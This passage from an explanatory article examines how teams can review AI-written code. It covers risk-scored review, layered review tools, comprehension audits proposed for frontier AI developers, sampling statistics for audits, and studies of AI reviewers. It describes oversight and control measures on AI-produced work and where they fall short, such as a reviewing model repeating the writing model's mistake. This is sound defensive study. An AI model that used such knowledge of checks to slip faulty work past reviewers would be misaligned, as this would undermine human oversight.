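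The reviewer can also ask a named person to explain the change. If the reviewer asks about a lost reply and the submitter can't point to the key, the reviewer has found either a fault or something nobody has checked. Expecting such questions may make submitters check more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

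The test with the lost reply is the most dependable of these because it fails whether or not the person running it understands payments. It also keeps running on later changes. But someone has to think of the test first, and an explanation or a reimplementation may give them the idea.

### Limits, disclosure and review by risk

These methods all take time, which reviewers with long queues don't have. A team can limit the size of each change, but splitting a change did not help reviewers find more defects in the one small experiment described earlier. A size limit also doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review, since an agent can submit ten changes of 200 lines instead of one of 2,000. To reduce the total, a team would have to limit how many changes each person can have waiting for review.

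Disclosure rules require submitters to label AI-written code. These labels have led reviewers to look at code for longer, but they won't help reviewers choose which changes to study once nearly every change has one. The rules might be more useful if they required submitters to state which parts a person has read and which kinds of failure they have tested for.

Some experimental evidence supports matching code review to the risk of each change. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues gave 26 of their 48 participants a tool called Gherald, which shows how much experience a change's author has with the project and how often the changed files and functions have had bugs. All participants ranked three small changes by risk and then looked for defects in them. At least one known defect was found by 13 of the 26 participants with the tool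 and 5 of the 22 without it. On average, participants with the tool found 30% of the known defects, while those without it found 12%.

Yu and colleagues had calculated that their experiment needed 106 participants, but only 90 people finished. The researchers excluded almost half of those for reasons such as submitting incomplete reviews or not understanding the code. The improvement in defects found was statistically significant, but the improvement in defects found per hour was not.

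Gherald scores the risk of a file as

log(*c* + 2) × (*b* + 1)/(*c* − *b* + 1)

where *c* is the number of recent changes to the file and *b* the number of recent bugs, with older ones counting for less. A file with ten recent changes and four bugs scores about eight times as high as one with ten changes and no bugs. The score depends on how often the file has gone wrong, not on how much harm a fault would do. If the shop's payment code has had no bugs so far, the retry would get a low score, even though it could charge thousands of customers twice. A team could add a simple rule that any change to payment code needs a careful review, whatever its score.

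### Reviewing a large change in layers

Reviewers also need to know where to look within a change. *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), by the programming-tool company JetBrains, argues that a diff works well for reviewing a colleague's code because the reviewer knows which parts the colleague understands well. A model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so the reviewer has to read everything closely or guess which parts are doubtful.

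Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with developers on an alternative with three levels:

- The overview shows which parts of the program the change affects and how data moves between them. It can also include an AI-written walk-through of the reasons for the change.
- File analysis rates the risk of each file and line. An AI "judge" marks possible problems in red or yellow.
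- Snippet review divides the change into "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that can go in without breaking the program or its tests. Each chunk links to the part of the prompt it answers.

For the payment fix, the overview could prevent one mistake by showing the reviewer that the change affects how the shop charges cards. But a walk-through by the model that wrote the code would probably repeat its false assumption. Similarly, Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's reasoning is as hard to inspect as that of the model it judges. They suggest using the judge to direct attention, not to decide whether the code is correct.

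The design began with a workshop in which 17 practitioners listed problems with reviewing AI-written code and voted on which were dangerous. Problems of trust got 12 of the 17 votes. Seven of them returned to sketch solutions, which the researchers developed into a prototype. The researchers then showed an animation of the prototype in an online survey. Of the 97 responses, they discarded 54 that appeared to come from language models, leaving 43. The three levels received average ratings between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, and 63% of respondents expected the tool to reduce their effort.

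These results show that the idea appeals to developers, but not that it makes review more thorough, because nobody used the prototype to look for defects. About a third of the respondents had also taken part in the earlier workshops, and JetBrains, which helped fund the study, could sell such a tool. The measure of risk is also unsettled. The practitioners treated files that seldom change as riskier, whereas if two files have the same ratio of bugs to changes, Gherald gives a higher score to the one that changes more often.

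### Comprehension audits

A tool can direct a reviewer to the risky code, but someone still has to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether anyone does. They designed the procedure for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems:

1. Independent auditors with the necessary expertise learn how the company's systems work and follow its development.
2. They choose a contribution, such as a new component or an experiment, either at random or because of warning signs. It may include many pull requests.
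3. They study its code, specification and history and prepare questions, without telling the people responsible.
4. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the contributors can't learn the material just before it.
5. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. The auditors follow up on weak answers.
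6. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. To pass, at least one contributor must be able to answer on each important aspect. The auditors look for evidence that this understanding existed when the team accepted the work.
7. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the contributors have closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release. Contributors can appeal, and the company must not punish individuals.

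In an invented example, a team has built a system that runs experiments and promotes the model with the best score. The team explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team leader wrongly says the system excludes it. The code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every pull request and all the automated checks had passed. An auditor could find the double charge in the same way. The submitter would explain correctly that the code resends a charge after a timeout, and the auditor would ask what happens if the first charge succeeded.

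The audit tests understanding, not the quality of the work. In a second invented example, an engineer never finds the cause of a strange result and gives a poor reason for ignoring it. She still passes because she knows what she did and what remains unexplained.

Nobody has yet tried the procedure. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours per audit. That is far too long to spend on an ordinary pull request, but a small team could use the central idea by occasionally picking a merged change and asking its submitter to explain it without AI help.

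### How many changes to check

A team that can't check everything carefully can check a random sample. As noted earlier, if *n* checks find no defects, the defect rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because, if a share *p* of merged changes have a defect, the chance that *n* randomly chosen changes are all free of defects is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show that fewer than 1% of changes are defective, the team would need about 300 checks without finding a defect.

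The same formula gives the number of audits needed to find at least one problem. Bodkin and colleagues used it to plan comprehension audits, and the table extends their figures.

| True failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

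A few audits can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but it takes many to show that problems are rare. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The team chooses the changes at random. Choosing risky ones finds more defects but doesn't give the overall rate.
- Defects occur independently. If an agent repeats one mistake in twenty similar changes, those changes provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones.
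- The audit finds every defect that is there. If it finds only 44%, the share that di Biase's reviewers found, 300 clean audits show only that the rate is below about 2.3%.
- The rate stays the same throughout. A team that merges 300 changes a month and audits a tenth of them needs ten months to reach 300, and by then it may be using a different model.

If one of the 300 sampled changes has a defect, the upper limit on the defect rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

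Sampling changes after they merge measures the defects that authors, tests and reviewers all missed, which are the ones the shop's customers will encounter. It can't prevent those defects, so the most dangerous changes still need a check before they merge.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can look at every change, which people can't. Heander and colleagues cite a GitHub report that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. In the largest study of the effects, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They compared reviews before generative AI, reviews with language models that comment on the code, and reviews with agents that can also search the project and run tools.

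In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually or moved quickly to agents, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents reached a decision faster than human-only reviews. But no combination of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality, and most combinations that included AI carried a higher risk to quality.

Zhong and colleagues did not measure quality by counting missed defects. They looked for six warning signs:

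- The decision took more than two days.
- The same reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests.
- The change exceeded 500 lines.
- Reviewers requested changes more than three times.
- The description was empty or lacked context.
- Nobody but the author took part.

Some of these signs are weak evidence of how well an AI reviewer works. A project that runs the same AI reviewer on everything will show the second sign even if the reviewer is excellent. Reviews involving agents also tended to cover larger changes, which could explain some of the extra risk.

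Size may also explain some of the extra speed, because the researchers divided the time to a decision by the number of lines changed. If two changes each wait one day and one is twice as long, the longer one appears to take half as much time per line. The study is therefore a good reason not to treat a quick decision as a sign of a good review, but it doesn't show whether AI reviewers miss more defects than people do.

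A more basic problem is that the model reviewing the code may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If both treat a timeout as proof that no payment went through, the reviewing model will approve the faulty code. Using another company's model may help, but it could still make the same mistake. It would be safer to run the test with the lost reply and give the reviewing model the result, since official test results made most AI reviewers more accurate in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

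Even a weak AI reviewer can be better than none. If 100 changes each have a fault and no person will review them, an AI reviewer that catches 30 of the faults leaves 70. This is a strong argument for using one on the many pull requests that nobody reviews, as long as its false alarms don't waste too much of the authors' time.

The argument is weaker when a person would have reviewed the changes anyway. Suppose she would catch 50 of the 100 faults alone. If the AI reviewer first removes 30, and she still catches half of the other 70, 35 get through. But if the AI reviewer finds only faults she would have caught herself, she catches 20 of the remaining 70, and 50 get through, as they would have without it. If its approval also leads her to read less carefully, more than 50 will get through.

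Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an additional control, but argue that it can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. They are concerned with AI systems that help build their successors, where an undetected fault could do far more harm than a double charge. For a low-risk change to a website, a team might reasonably accept an AI reviewer's approval if random audits of its merged changes keep finding few defects.
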